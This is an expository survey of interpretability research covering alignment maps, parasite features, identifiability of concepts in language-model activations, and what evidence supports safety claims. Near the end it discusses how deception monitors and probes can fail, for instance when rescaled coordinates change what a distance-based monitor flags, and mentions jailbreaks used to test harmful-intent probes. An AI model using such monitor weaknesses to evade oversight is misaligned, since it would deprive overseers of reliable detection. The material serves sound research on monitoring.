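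As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

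Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the network learned up to four logic gates at once, and then levelled off. This is presumably because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so the same effect may reduce the number of explanations for them, but results from six logic gates are weak evidence for this.

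Méloux and co-authors also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### A map that can fit anything

The XOR search matched variables to groups of neurons. Alignment maps allow more freedom, because they re-express activations in new coordinates and have to be invertible but not linear. In July 2025, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no further restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that meets five assumptions:

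1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible output, some activation vector makes that output the clear winner.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
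5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability one for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to rank some tokens first, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof constructs a map that gives every activation vector its own number in every coordinate. This is possible because the inputs are countable, so only countably many activation vectors occur in a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. Each coordinate of the mapped vector then identifies the entire input, which determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

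Replacing one coordinate of the base input with the same coordinate from a different source input gives a combination that no input produces, so the map can translate it back into any activation vector not already matched to another combination. The combination also identifies both inputs, which determines the algorithm's output after the swap. The map can therefore translate the combination into an activation vector that makes the network produce that output.

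The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small changes to the vector don't change the winner when it wins by a clear margin, so uncountably many vectors work. Each combination can therefore have its own vector, which keeps the map invertible.

Such a map amounts to a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to turn the chosen activations into an output, so the perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network solves the task on its own.

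### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that anyone would find one by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiments on distributed alignment search (DAS), comparing the usual rotations with nonlinear maps implemented as invertible neural networks.

The first task was hierarchical equality, which compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA fell substantially in the network's third layer, as it had in the original work. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop depended on the choice of map. A researcher who used only rotations might conclude that the network represents the two equality relations early on and that they are harder to find later.

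The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. Chance is about 50%. However, the IIA for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the networks did encode the object, but that the trained maps weren't flexible enough to use that information.

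The second task was closer to ordinary language. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the answer is the other person. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

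They followed the largest model through its training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps.

| Alignment map | Alignment with the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, eight layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Nonlinear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only once the model was fully trained |

The linear maps' success roughly followed the model's accuracy. This is the best argument for linear maps in these experiments, because a useful test should fail on a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues also have the intuition that the result favours linear representations, but say they can't justify it formally.

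### Why linearity is not a full cure

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores variables linearly, which is part of what the search was supposed to find out. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, as small recurrent networks do with onion codes, a linear search may fail to find it. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

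Makelov and co-authors described one way linear swaps can mislead, which Sutter and colleagues summarise in *Parasite Features*. It involves two directions in activation space. Activations along the first vary between inputs according to the concept but have no effect on the output. The second direction is dormant, meaning that activations along it don't distinguish the inputs, but an intervention that changed them would change the output.

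Suppose x measures the first direction and is either −1 or 1, while y measures the second and is always 0. The network would answer "no" if y were below −0.5 and "yes" if y were above 0.5, but since y stays at 0, some other part of the network determines the answer. Let the base be (−1, 0) and the source (1, 0). Swapping along the diagonal between the two directions adds half the difference in x to both coordinates. The result is (0, 1), and the network answers "yes". The diagonal seems to hold the concept, although the network doesn't normally use either direction to transmit it.

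Makelov and co-authors called this an illusion because the swap relies on a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and co-authors replied that a faithful representation can also involve such a direction. Suppose the network encodes the concept along the diagonal, so that its activations (x, y) are either (−1, −1) or (1, 1), and later layers use only y. A swap along the diagonal then changes x, which has no effect on the output, but it also changes y just as the network itself would.

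| Activations for the two values of the concept | Swap x alone | Swap y alone | Swap along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (1, 0): illusion | No effect | No effect | Answer changes |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1): faithful | No effect | Answer changes | Answer changes |

A successful swap along the diagonal can't distinguish the two cases, but in this simple example swapping y alone can. So Wu and co-authors are right that using an inactive direction isn't in itself a fault. They also argue, as Méloux and co-authors report, that the explanations found by DAS still let researchers predict and control the output. That may be enough for someone who only wants control, but in the first case it doesn't reveal how the network reaches its answer.

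### Gender that controls verb number

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that the network does use. Sutter and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a model that writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Some direction in its activations must influence whether the verb is singular or plural. They then imagine copying the model and adding one neuron, which is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy writes the same text as the original.

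Nothing in the copy connects gender to verb number. But an alignment map can use a direction at 45 degrees to both the new neuron and the number direction. If the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, swapping the activation's component along this direction can make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". The test would then support an algorithm in which women take plural verbs.

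Real models don't need an extra neuron for this to happen, because they often have directions that separate inputs by gender anyway. Sutter and colleagues define the general case with two kinds of direction:

- Along a *discriminative direction*, all inputs with a property lie on one side of a gap and all inputs without it lie on the other.
- Along a *steering direction*, the output has one form when the activations are beyond a threshold on one side, and the other form when they are beyond a threshold on the opposite side.

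An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, although the two are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues admit that causal independence is hard to define, but say it should usually be enough to show that the properties associated with the two directions are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or that moving along the discriminative direction does not change the steering threshold.

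The illusion that Makelov and co-authors describe is a special case because it involves a dormant direction. A parasite feature doesn't require one, since ordinary sentences already vary in grammatical number. The altered activations may therefore resemble ones the network produces on other inputs, so a check for unnatural activations could miss the problem.

### When linear maps and rotations find parasites

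After an invertible linear change of coordinates, swapping one coordinate has the effect

h′ = h_base + [r·(h_source − h_base)]w.

The swap reads a value from each of the two inputs along the direction r and writes the difference along w. The only constraint is that r·w = 1. Let the discriminative direction d and the steering direction s be orthogonal unit vectors. Then r = d and w = d + λs satisfy the constraint for any number λ. With this choice, the swap reads gender and writes λ times the difference into verb number.

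A parasite feature exists if some λ is large enough that every swap between genders changes the verb, but small enough that no swap within a gender does. Suppose the gender coordinate lies between −1.1 and −0.9 for men and between 0.9 and 1.1 for women. All the subjects are singular and have a number coordinate of −2. The verb is plural when the number coordinate is above 1 and singular when it is below −1.

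Replacing a man with a woman changes the gender coordinate by at least 1.8 and must raise the number coordinate by more than 3, so λ must be above about 1.67. Replacing one woman with another changes the gender coordinate by at most 0.2 and must change the number coordinate by less than 1, so λ must be below 5. Any λ between these bounds works.

The theorem for linear maps states the general condition, which is that the two groups must be far enough apart compared with the spread within each group. It also covers directions that aren't at right angles. Sutter and colleagues expect the condition to hold often, because activations tend to cluster by properties of the input.

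Restricting the search to rotations makes parasite features less likely but doesn't exclude them. With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, which rules out amplification. In the example, the push along the number direction can then be at most half the difference in gender. This moves the number coordinate from −2 to about −1, which is far from enough to make the verb plural. But if the gender coordinate were always below −3 for men and above 3 for women, half the difference would exceed 3 and the verb would become plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can find parasite features when the separation is this large and the spread within each group is small.

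### Verb agreement and addition

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each one rotates the whole activation space, then applies an invertible linear transformation to just two of the new coordinates.

For the agreement task, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences so that a feminine subject would make Pythia-1B favour a plural verb. They tested the maps on 50 new pairs. The slightly more flexible maps controlled the verb more strongly than rotations did, and the effect was largest in layer 4.

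Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on two other models and measured how many times likelier the intended verb form became relative to the other one. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the factor was about 17 with the flexible map and 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, it was about 12 with either map. Rotations may have found parasites there too, but they leave this open.

This example does little harm because nobody would seriously propose that women take plural verbs. The addition task is more troubling because researchers had proposed its variable, in an interpretability benchmark, as a plausible part of a real language model. The variable represents the one that people carry from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64. If a language model has this variable, replacing its value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from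 91 to 81.

Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but rotations fail to find a carry variable in it. A slightly more flexible map succeeds, with the best results in layer 20. By the usual standard, this would count as finding the variable, but three further tests suggest that the map's success depends on something other than a separate carry variable.

In the first test, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates that the map had singled out, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. All the original sums lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. When they repeated the test on real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that gave the matching verb form.

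In the second test, deleting the plane from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. A network that relied on this plane for carrying should have done much worse. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Finally, they trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, although carrying can only change a sum by 10. For each number, the maps succeeded in at least 96.6% of swaps. The result for 10 is therefore weak evidence of how the model adds.

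This shows that a high IIA wasn't good evidence for the variable that the map found. Llama might still represent a carry variable nonlinearly.

### Ways to narrow the search

One reply is to limit the alignment maps. This deals with the 2025 theorem, because its proof needs maps that can act as lookup tables. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's IIA and its complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a very flexible probe can memorise the answers. They tried controlling for memorisation and measuring a probe's complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Limiting the maps doesn't help with the XOR network, where Méloux and co-authors matched variables to groups of neurons without even a rotation, and it gives only partial protection against parasites.

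Another reply is that an alignment should work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their nonlinear maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than how the model uses word order. Requiring alignments to generalise is therefore a good answer to the perfect scores on untrained models.

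Testing a map on words it hasn't seen in training is a weaker answer to parasites. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a map made Llama's judgement of a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment. For example, swapping the value from a sentence about breakfast into a favourable sentence about a concert was supposed to make "negative" more likely. The map also worked on nouns and adjectives that weren't in its training data, raising the odds of the intended answer over the other by a factor of 37.

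Geiger and colleagues use a broader notion of generalisation, in which an explanation should predict what the network does on new inputs when nobody intervenes. This requirement rules out the gender algorithm, because that algorithm predicts "The woman next to the counter are", which a competent model doesn't write. But it doesn't rule out the carry variable, because an algorithm that carries correctly gives the right sums, and so does Llama.

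Méloux and co-authors suggest requiring an explanation to account for the network's whole state, with causal reasons for ignoring any part of it. This could eliminate many of the 85 XOR circuits, since a circuit may compute XOR on its own while leaving out neurons that matter in the full network. It would also count against the carry variable, because the model adds almost as well without it. The requirement seems less useful against the theorem, whose maps already re-express every layer completely. Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation, but this didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments.

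Finally, researchers can accept that several explanations are valid. Physicists do this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and co-authors consider this reasonable for someone who wants to predict or control a network, and it may be the best answer to the XOR results. But it only covers explanations whose predictions are correct. A researcher could use the plane found in Llama to change 91 into 81, but would be wrong to predict that deleting the plane stops the model from carrying.

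## Whether the data's factors are the variables the model uses

A swap can succeed with a variable that the network doesn't use. Methods that start from the data may similarly recover a real property of the text that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers disagree about whether a concept should be a latent factor, which is part of the process that produced the data, or a causal variable, which is part of the network's computation.

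### How factors and variables come apart

Suppose reviews vary in length, c₁, and formality, c₂, and that one layer of a network stores each on its own coordinate. If the two factors are independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis recovers both from that layer's activations, up to order and scale. But the next layer computes only their sum, c₁ + c₂, and uses it to predict how many readers will find the review helpful. Raising length by 1 and lowering formality by 1 therefore changes both factors but not the prediction.

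Some decodable properties have no effect on the model's computation. Menon and co-authors trained SAEs on small models that had learned formal languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. They found dictionary elements that tracked properties of the input but didn't always affect what the model computed.

Conversely, a network can use a variable that nobody would list as a factor. The transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, places each number on circles. If the numbers wrap at 113 and a circle has frequency 5, the number a sits 5a/113 of a turn from the start, so 23 sits at 115/113 of a turn, just past 0. The network adds numbers by combining such angles. People don't need a quantity that puts 23 next to 0 in order to add, and the process that generated the data, drawing two numbers and adding them, doesn't involve one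 either.

Still, there is a good reason to expect some overlap. If the text so far, x, and the next token, y, are related only through latent factors z, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|z) p(z|x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of factor values. A perfect predictor therefore needs nothing from the text except the probabilities of the factor values. But it doesn't have to store each factor separately. If helpfulness really depends only on the sum of length and formality, a network that computes only the sum predicts perfectly.

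### From superposition to sparse codes

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that trained networks do encode the data's factors and that researchers can extract them. Their argument has four steps:

1. A few active factors out of a very large number produce each input, through an unknown nonlinear process.
2. Training makes the network undo the nonlinearity, so that its activations are a linear function of the factors, y = Φz.
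3. Because few factors are active at a time, sparse coding can recover z from y, up to order and scale.
4. Nobody knows the true factors, so researchers check the result by measuring how interpretable the features are.

The second step, that the map from factors to activations is linear, is surprising. Adding a photograph of an elephant to one of a pink ball, pixel by pixel, gives a blurred double exposure instead of a picture of both. But when Klindt and colleagues added an image model's activation vectors for the two pictures, the sum was close to the model's vector for a picture containing both objects. Their proof relies on a theorem by Reizinger and co-authors about networks trained to classify inputs. The map is linear if the data meet the theorem's assumptions and the network reaches the lowest possible loss.

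The third step needs more than about K log(N/K) dimensions, ignoring a constant, where N is the number of factors and K is the number active at once. By this rule, 4,096 dimensions would be enough for about 500 active factors out of a million. But the rule assumes Φ is known, and an SAE has to learn it.

The weakest premise is that the second step still holds in the setting where the third is needed. The linear theorem assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are factors, but Klindt and colleagues turn to sparse coding because they expect many more factors than dimensions. They list this mismatch as an open problem. The theorem also concerns dense factors that lie on a sphere, while sparse coding needs sparse factors in ordinary space, so no single set of assumptions currently supports both steps.

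Simple addition also loses information about which properties belong to the same object. "A blue triangle and a red square" gives the same sum as "a blue square and a red triangle". A network that distinguishes the two must either have factors for combinations, such as "blue triangle", or combine factors in some other way.

The interpretability check gives higher scores to factors that people recognise. In one study that Klindt and colleagues describe, Murphy and co-authors compared sparse word vectors with ordinary ones. People's precision on a test of interpretability was 92% with the sparse vectors and 46% with the ordinary ones, but both kinds predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. A score of this kind would also count against the circles that the network relies on for modular addition.

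### Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts

More recent methods add assumptions meant to make features of language models identifiable. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies an autoencoder to differences between activation vectors instead of the vectors themselves, and doesn't require labels for which concepts changed. In the paper's example, the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in the opening adjective, the colour and the texture, but share the shape and the object.

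If activations are a linear function of concepts, z = Ac, then the difference between two activation vectors is A times the difference between their concepts, so concepts that stay the same cancel out. The model may therefore encode far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts that vary within pairs are no more numerous than the dimensions and have linearly independent directions.

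The sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct the differences with a linear encoder and decoder, using few features for each pair. Accurate reconstruction alone determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. Joshi and colleagues prove that sparsity reduces this ambiguity to permutation and scaling if the pairs are varied enough. Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector for one concept.

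The theorem assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair. It also uses the number of nonzero features, whereas training uses the L1 norm. Joshi and colleagues report that the method still works reasonably well when there are more features than varying concepts.

### Why concepts must sometimes change separately

Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic and a third in both. The table shows how many nonzero features each of three possible representations needs.

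| Features | Only sentiment changes | Only topic changes | Both change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment; topic | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Sentiment; sentiment + topic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Sentiment + topic; sentiment − topic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The true concepts need the fewest features, so the sparsity constraint selects them. If both concepts change in every pair, all three representations need two features, so the constraint cannot distinguish among them.

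The problem gets worse if the sizes of the changes also have a fixed ratio. Let a₁ and a₂ be the directions for sentiment and topic, and suppose the change in topic is always twice the change in sentiment. Every difference then lies along a₁ + 2a₂, so the autoencoder can learn only that direction, and steering with it changes both concepts.

If only one of two concepts ever changes alone, the sparsest features may not be the true concepts. Suppose sentiment sometimes changes without topic, but topic never changes without sentiment. The features "sentiment + topic" and "topic" then need exactly as many nonzero entries as the true concepts. The decoder's steering vector for topic would be a₂ − a₁, where a₁ and a₂ are the true vectors for sentiment and topic, so steering a text towards science, for example, would also make it more negative.

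The exact condition is that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together vary all the others. No concept has to change alone. For example, if the concepts are sentiment, topic and formality, the condition can be met with pairs that each change two of the three.

This guarantee concerns what the activations encode. It would apply just as well to a concept that the model encodes and never uses.

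### Recovering the probability of a concept

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, aim to recover the probability of each concept given the text so far, which is the quantity that a perfect predictor needs. They assume that concepts have discrete values, such as positive or negative sentiment, and that a context and the next token are related only through them. Their theorem states that a language model's final activation vector is then approximately

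f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁|x), …, log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b,

where the list contains the log-probability of every value of every concept.

The theorem has three conditions. The output vectors must be diverse, as in the earlier results on models that make the same predictions. The context must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. Any two tokens must suggest nearly the same distribution of concepts.

The last condition is hard to accept. Liu and colleagues defend it by saying that a typical token concerns only a few concepts. But if "queen" implies a female referent with probability 0.95 and "king" with probability 0.05, the two distributions are at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. When 0.01 nats of uncertainty about the concepts remain, the theorem needs this distance to be far below about 0.22. The condition is therefore hard to meet for word pairs that differ clearly in a concept, which are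 the pairs researchers use to find concepts.

Even if the theorem applies, recovering the concepts still requires undoing the mixing matrix A, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has many solutions. To choose among them, they assume that few concept values are probable in a given context. Suppose the text is "The film was wonderful" and the model gives positive sentiment a probability of 0.98. The log-probability of "positive" is −0.02 and that of "negative" is −3.9, so the active value is the one nearest zero. Concept Component Analysis therefore penalises an approximation of the probabilities instead of the features themselves. The classical uniqueness theorems don't directly apply, because they require the linearly mixed quantities to be sparse, and here those quantities are log-probabilities, most of which are far from zero.

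Liu and colleagues trained 12 versions of the method and compared the best ones with three kinds of SAE on five models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families. As a reference, they trained linear classifiers on 27 counterfactual pairs from Park and colleagues, where the two members of each pair differ in one concept. The best version's features had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the classifiers' outputs, versus 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs.

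Part of this gap may come from using correlation as the measure. The new method's encoder is close to linear, like the classifiers, while SAEs set most readings to zero. If a classifier's scores follow a bell curve and an SAE element matches them exactly but sets the lower half to zero, the correlation is only 0.86.

The practical gains were mixed. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new features often did better than SAE features, but not significantly so. They did better on nearly all of the eight datasets that differed from the training data. All these comparisons measure what can be read from the features, and none tests whether changing a feature changes what the model writes.

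### Concepts that follow one another through a text

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens as extra evidence. (Song is also the first author of the earlier paper on the consistency of SAEs.) In their model, the activation vector at position t is a linear mix of concepts, xₜ = Azₜ, and the concepts follow

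zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + … + B_L zₜ₋L + Mzₜ + εₜ.

The B matrices describe how concepts at earlier tokens affect those at the current token, M describes effects between concepts at the same token, and ε is independent noise.

The first version of the paper claimed that the concepts are identifiable up to permutation and scaling. This claim relied on a theorem for nonlinear models, which uses the ways the past changes how present concepts depend on one another. In the NeurIPS version, Song and colleagues explain why this can't work in a linear model, where M stays the same regardless of the past. With three concepts and two links between them, the old proof would need five independent kinds of change, but the linear model provides at most three.

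Their replacement theorem assumes that there are no more concepts than dimensions, that the process is stable and that at most one noise source is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the noise sources are determined up to order and sign, but the concepts only up to an invertible linear map. To recover single concepts, Song and colleagues also require M to be as sparse as possible. They also require any concept that affects others at the same token to affect at least one that no other concept affects.

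A small example suggests that this extra condition is too weak. Let sentiment s and formality f follow

sₜ = 0.5sₜ₋₁ + noise, fₜ = 0.5fₜ₋₁ + 0.2sₜ + noise.

The condition holds, because sentiment is the only concept that affects another at the same token. Now replace formality with the blend r = f − 0.2s. Substituting gives

rₜ = 0.5rₜ₋₁ + 0.1sₜ₋₁ + noise.

The pair s and r fits the activations equally well and has no same-token effects, so preferring a sparse M means preferring the blend to formality. A weaker result in the same paper avoids this problem. If same-token effects occur only within separate groups of concepts, the groups are identifiable, but the concepts inside a group may be mixed.

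The method's main advantage is speed. On artificial data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. One earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another couldn't handle more than 16.

Song and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-160M, looking back up to 20 tokens. In American court documents, "appeals" near the start is often followed by "affirmed" at the end. To see how far this link stood out, they divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The result was 19.95 with their method and 0.54 with a regression on ordinary SAE features. For a similar pattern in emails, the scores were 2.66 and 0.74.

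Most of their examples use 3,072 features for activation vectors with 768 entries, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The link between "appeals" and "affirmed" also exists in the documents. To show that the model uses this link, one would have to change the "appeals" feature and check whether "affirmed" becomes less likely.

### Steering one concept and watching the others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features recover the data's factors and whether the model uses those same features. They generated about 383,000 sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They then trained several kinds of SAE, including sparse shift autoencoders, on activations from Pythia-70M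 and Gemma 2 2B.

The correlational results were encouraging. Supervised probes recovered the concepts best, followed by sparse shift autoencoders. Most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5, but sparse shift autoencoders didn't get worse until the concepts always occurred together, as their theory predicts. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten features.

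For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues next chose the feature with the strongest estimated effect and set it to five times its highest normal level. They used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. The selectivity score is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts.

| Method | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma 2 2B |
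|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| TopK SAE | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| TopK SAE | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

When a feature steers sentiment, the sum covers eight values of the other concepts. A score of 0.30 therefore means the average side effect is about 40% as large as the intended effect. Some individual features did much better than these averages. A low correlation between concepts in the training data didn't make steering cleaner, and the method with an identifiability theorem was clearly ahead in only one of the four comparisons.

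These results don't contradict the theorem for sparse shift autoencoders. A vector can change exactly one concept in a middle layer, and that change can still affect other concepts in later layers. The side effects might also be smaller at normal strengths, and the test covered only four concepts in artificial sentences.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, which they interpret as a sign that the features act on separate subspaces. This is weak evidence, because a linear readout adds the effects of any two vectors, even identical ones.

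Putting features in separate subspaces wouldn't guarantee that they have independent effects. Suppose two features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers compute sentiment as x + 0.4y and domain as 0.4x + y, where x and y are the coordinates along those directions. The features are orthogonal, but steering either one changes both sentiment and domain. Training a dictionary to have more nearly orthogonal elements would therefore not be enough to make its concepts independently controllable.

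### Deleting features that track a single word

Features that respond to one word allow a cleaner test because there is little doubt about what they detect. Cho and colleagues deleted such features in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE family. In 178 of those layers, deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the word. Deletions in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly.

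The typical effect was small and depended on the kind of word. For numbers, deletion lowered the word's score by 0.52 on average, which reduces its odds against any other word by about 41% if the other word's score stays the same. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features, the average drop was 0.06, or about a 6% reduction in the odds. Deletion changed the score by more than 0.1 in either direction for only 13% of the noun features.

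So a feature can detect a word reliably and still contribute little to the model's prediction of it. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because other features may make up for the feature's removal, as Cho and colleagues found with the LlamaScope SAEs. To distinguish an unused feature from a redundant one, a researcher would have to simultaneously remove the word's information from all the features that carry it.

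## How much uniqueness each safety claim needs

Whether a feature is good enough depends on what it is used for. Flagging harmful prompts requires only a feature that reliably detects them, while deleting one dangerous fact requires finding that fact and leaving the model's other knowledge intact. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should match both the kind of evidence and the degree of uniqueness to their claim.

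### Three levels of claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" divides claims into three levels, from lowest to highest. An associational claim is about what occurs together. An interventional claim is about what happens when someone changes something. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

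In the refusal example, the probe supports an associational claim and overwriting activations supports an interventional one. The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a specific prompt on which a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards) worked.

This question is easier to answer for networks than for most systems, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with edited activations. If the model refuses in the rerun, the edit would have caused a refusal in the original run. But an investigator usually wants to know more, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. The rerun shows this only if the edit changes that recognition and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching activations gives the same result as a true counterfactual.

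The levels also separate sufficient causes from necessary ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two components detects harm. Switching one on makes the model refuse, so that component is sufficient. But on a prompt that activates both, the model still refuses if one is deleted, so that component isn't necessary and it would be wrong to call it *the* refusal mechanism.

### The wording of published claims

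Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. For each claim, they rated the level that the method can support and the level that the wording suggests. For example, they placed "is decodable from" at the lowest level and "encodes" or "the circuit" at the highest.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had wording that readers could take as claiming more than the evidence supports. Most of these were one level too high, typically because a paper described a patching result as a complete mechanism. Another 12.4% of all claims were two levels too high, typically because a paper used a probe to say what a model "encodes".

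The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. It falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overstatement. The survey also didn't account for hedges such as "may encode". The paper is inconsistent about "X encodes Y", which is an associational claim in its checklist for authors but a counterfactual one in its survey.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main scores with human oversight, and seven language models then rated every claim again. All seven agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of claims. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it rated 41.9% of claims as overstated, compared with 53.5% the first time. Joshi and colleagues warn that the survey measures how readers might misunderstand papers and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

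### Matching uniqueness to the task

Even with the right kind of evidence, several sets of features may fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues suggest how much of this ambiguity is acceptable in three common tasks.

| Task | How far the features must be determined |
|---|---|
| Classifying inputs | Up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a constant shift) |
| Steering | Up to mixing within blocks of related features |
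| Editing knowledge | As single elements |

These are proposals for research rather than theorems. The reasoning behind the first is that a classifier can learn from labels which combination of features to use. For example, if a method returns the sum and the difference of sentiment and formality, a classifier can recover sentiment as half the sum of those two features.

Rescaling the coordinates can change what some classifiers flag. Suppose the average activation vector is at the origin and a monitor flags any vector more than 1.2 away from it. The monitor flags (0, 1.5) but not (1, 0). Doubling the first coordinate and halving the second turns these vectors into (0, 0.75) and (2, 0), so the monitor now flags only the second. A monitor that measures distance relative to the data's covariance avoids this problem.

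Steering may need less uniqueness than the table suggests. A researcher with labelled examples can steer without identifying any features, by using a difference of average activations, which transforms with any linear change of coordinates. Blocks matter when the steering vector comes from unlabelled features, or when someone claims that steering doesn't affect other concepts.

Five safety claims show how the requirements grow.

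| Claim | Harmless changes to the features | What would make the claim false | Definition that can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects deception | Any affine map, if the probe is refitted | The probe tracks something that merely accompanied deception in its training data | Direction |
| Suppressing a feature changes behaviour for the stated reason | Mixing within the suppressed block | The edit works through another concept | Causal variable |
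| A piece of knowledge is gone | Reordering and rescaling | Another copy survives, or another prompt brings it back | Causal variable |
| The model has no hidden objective | Reordering and rescaling of a complete set of features | The objective lies outside the set | None with current methods |
| A feature is the same after further training | Reordering, and rescaling if thresholds are reset | The feature now tracks or does something else | Latent factor for its meaning, causal variable for its role |

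### Detecting deception

A monitor only needs a reading that is higher when the model is being deceptive, so an ordinary linear probe could be enough. The best evidence on this comes from a related task, detecting harmful intent.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a comparison of linear probes and SAE features on the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

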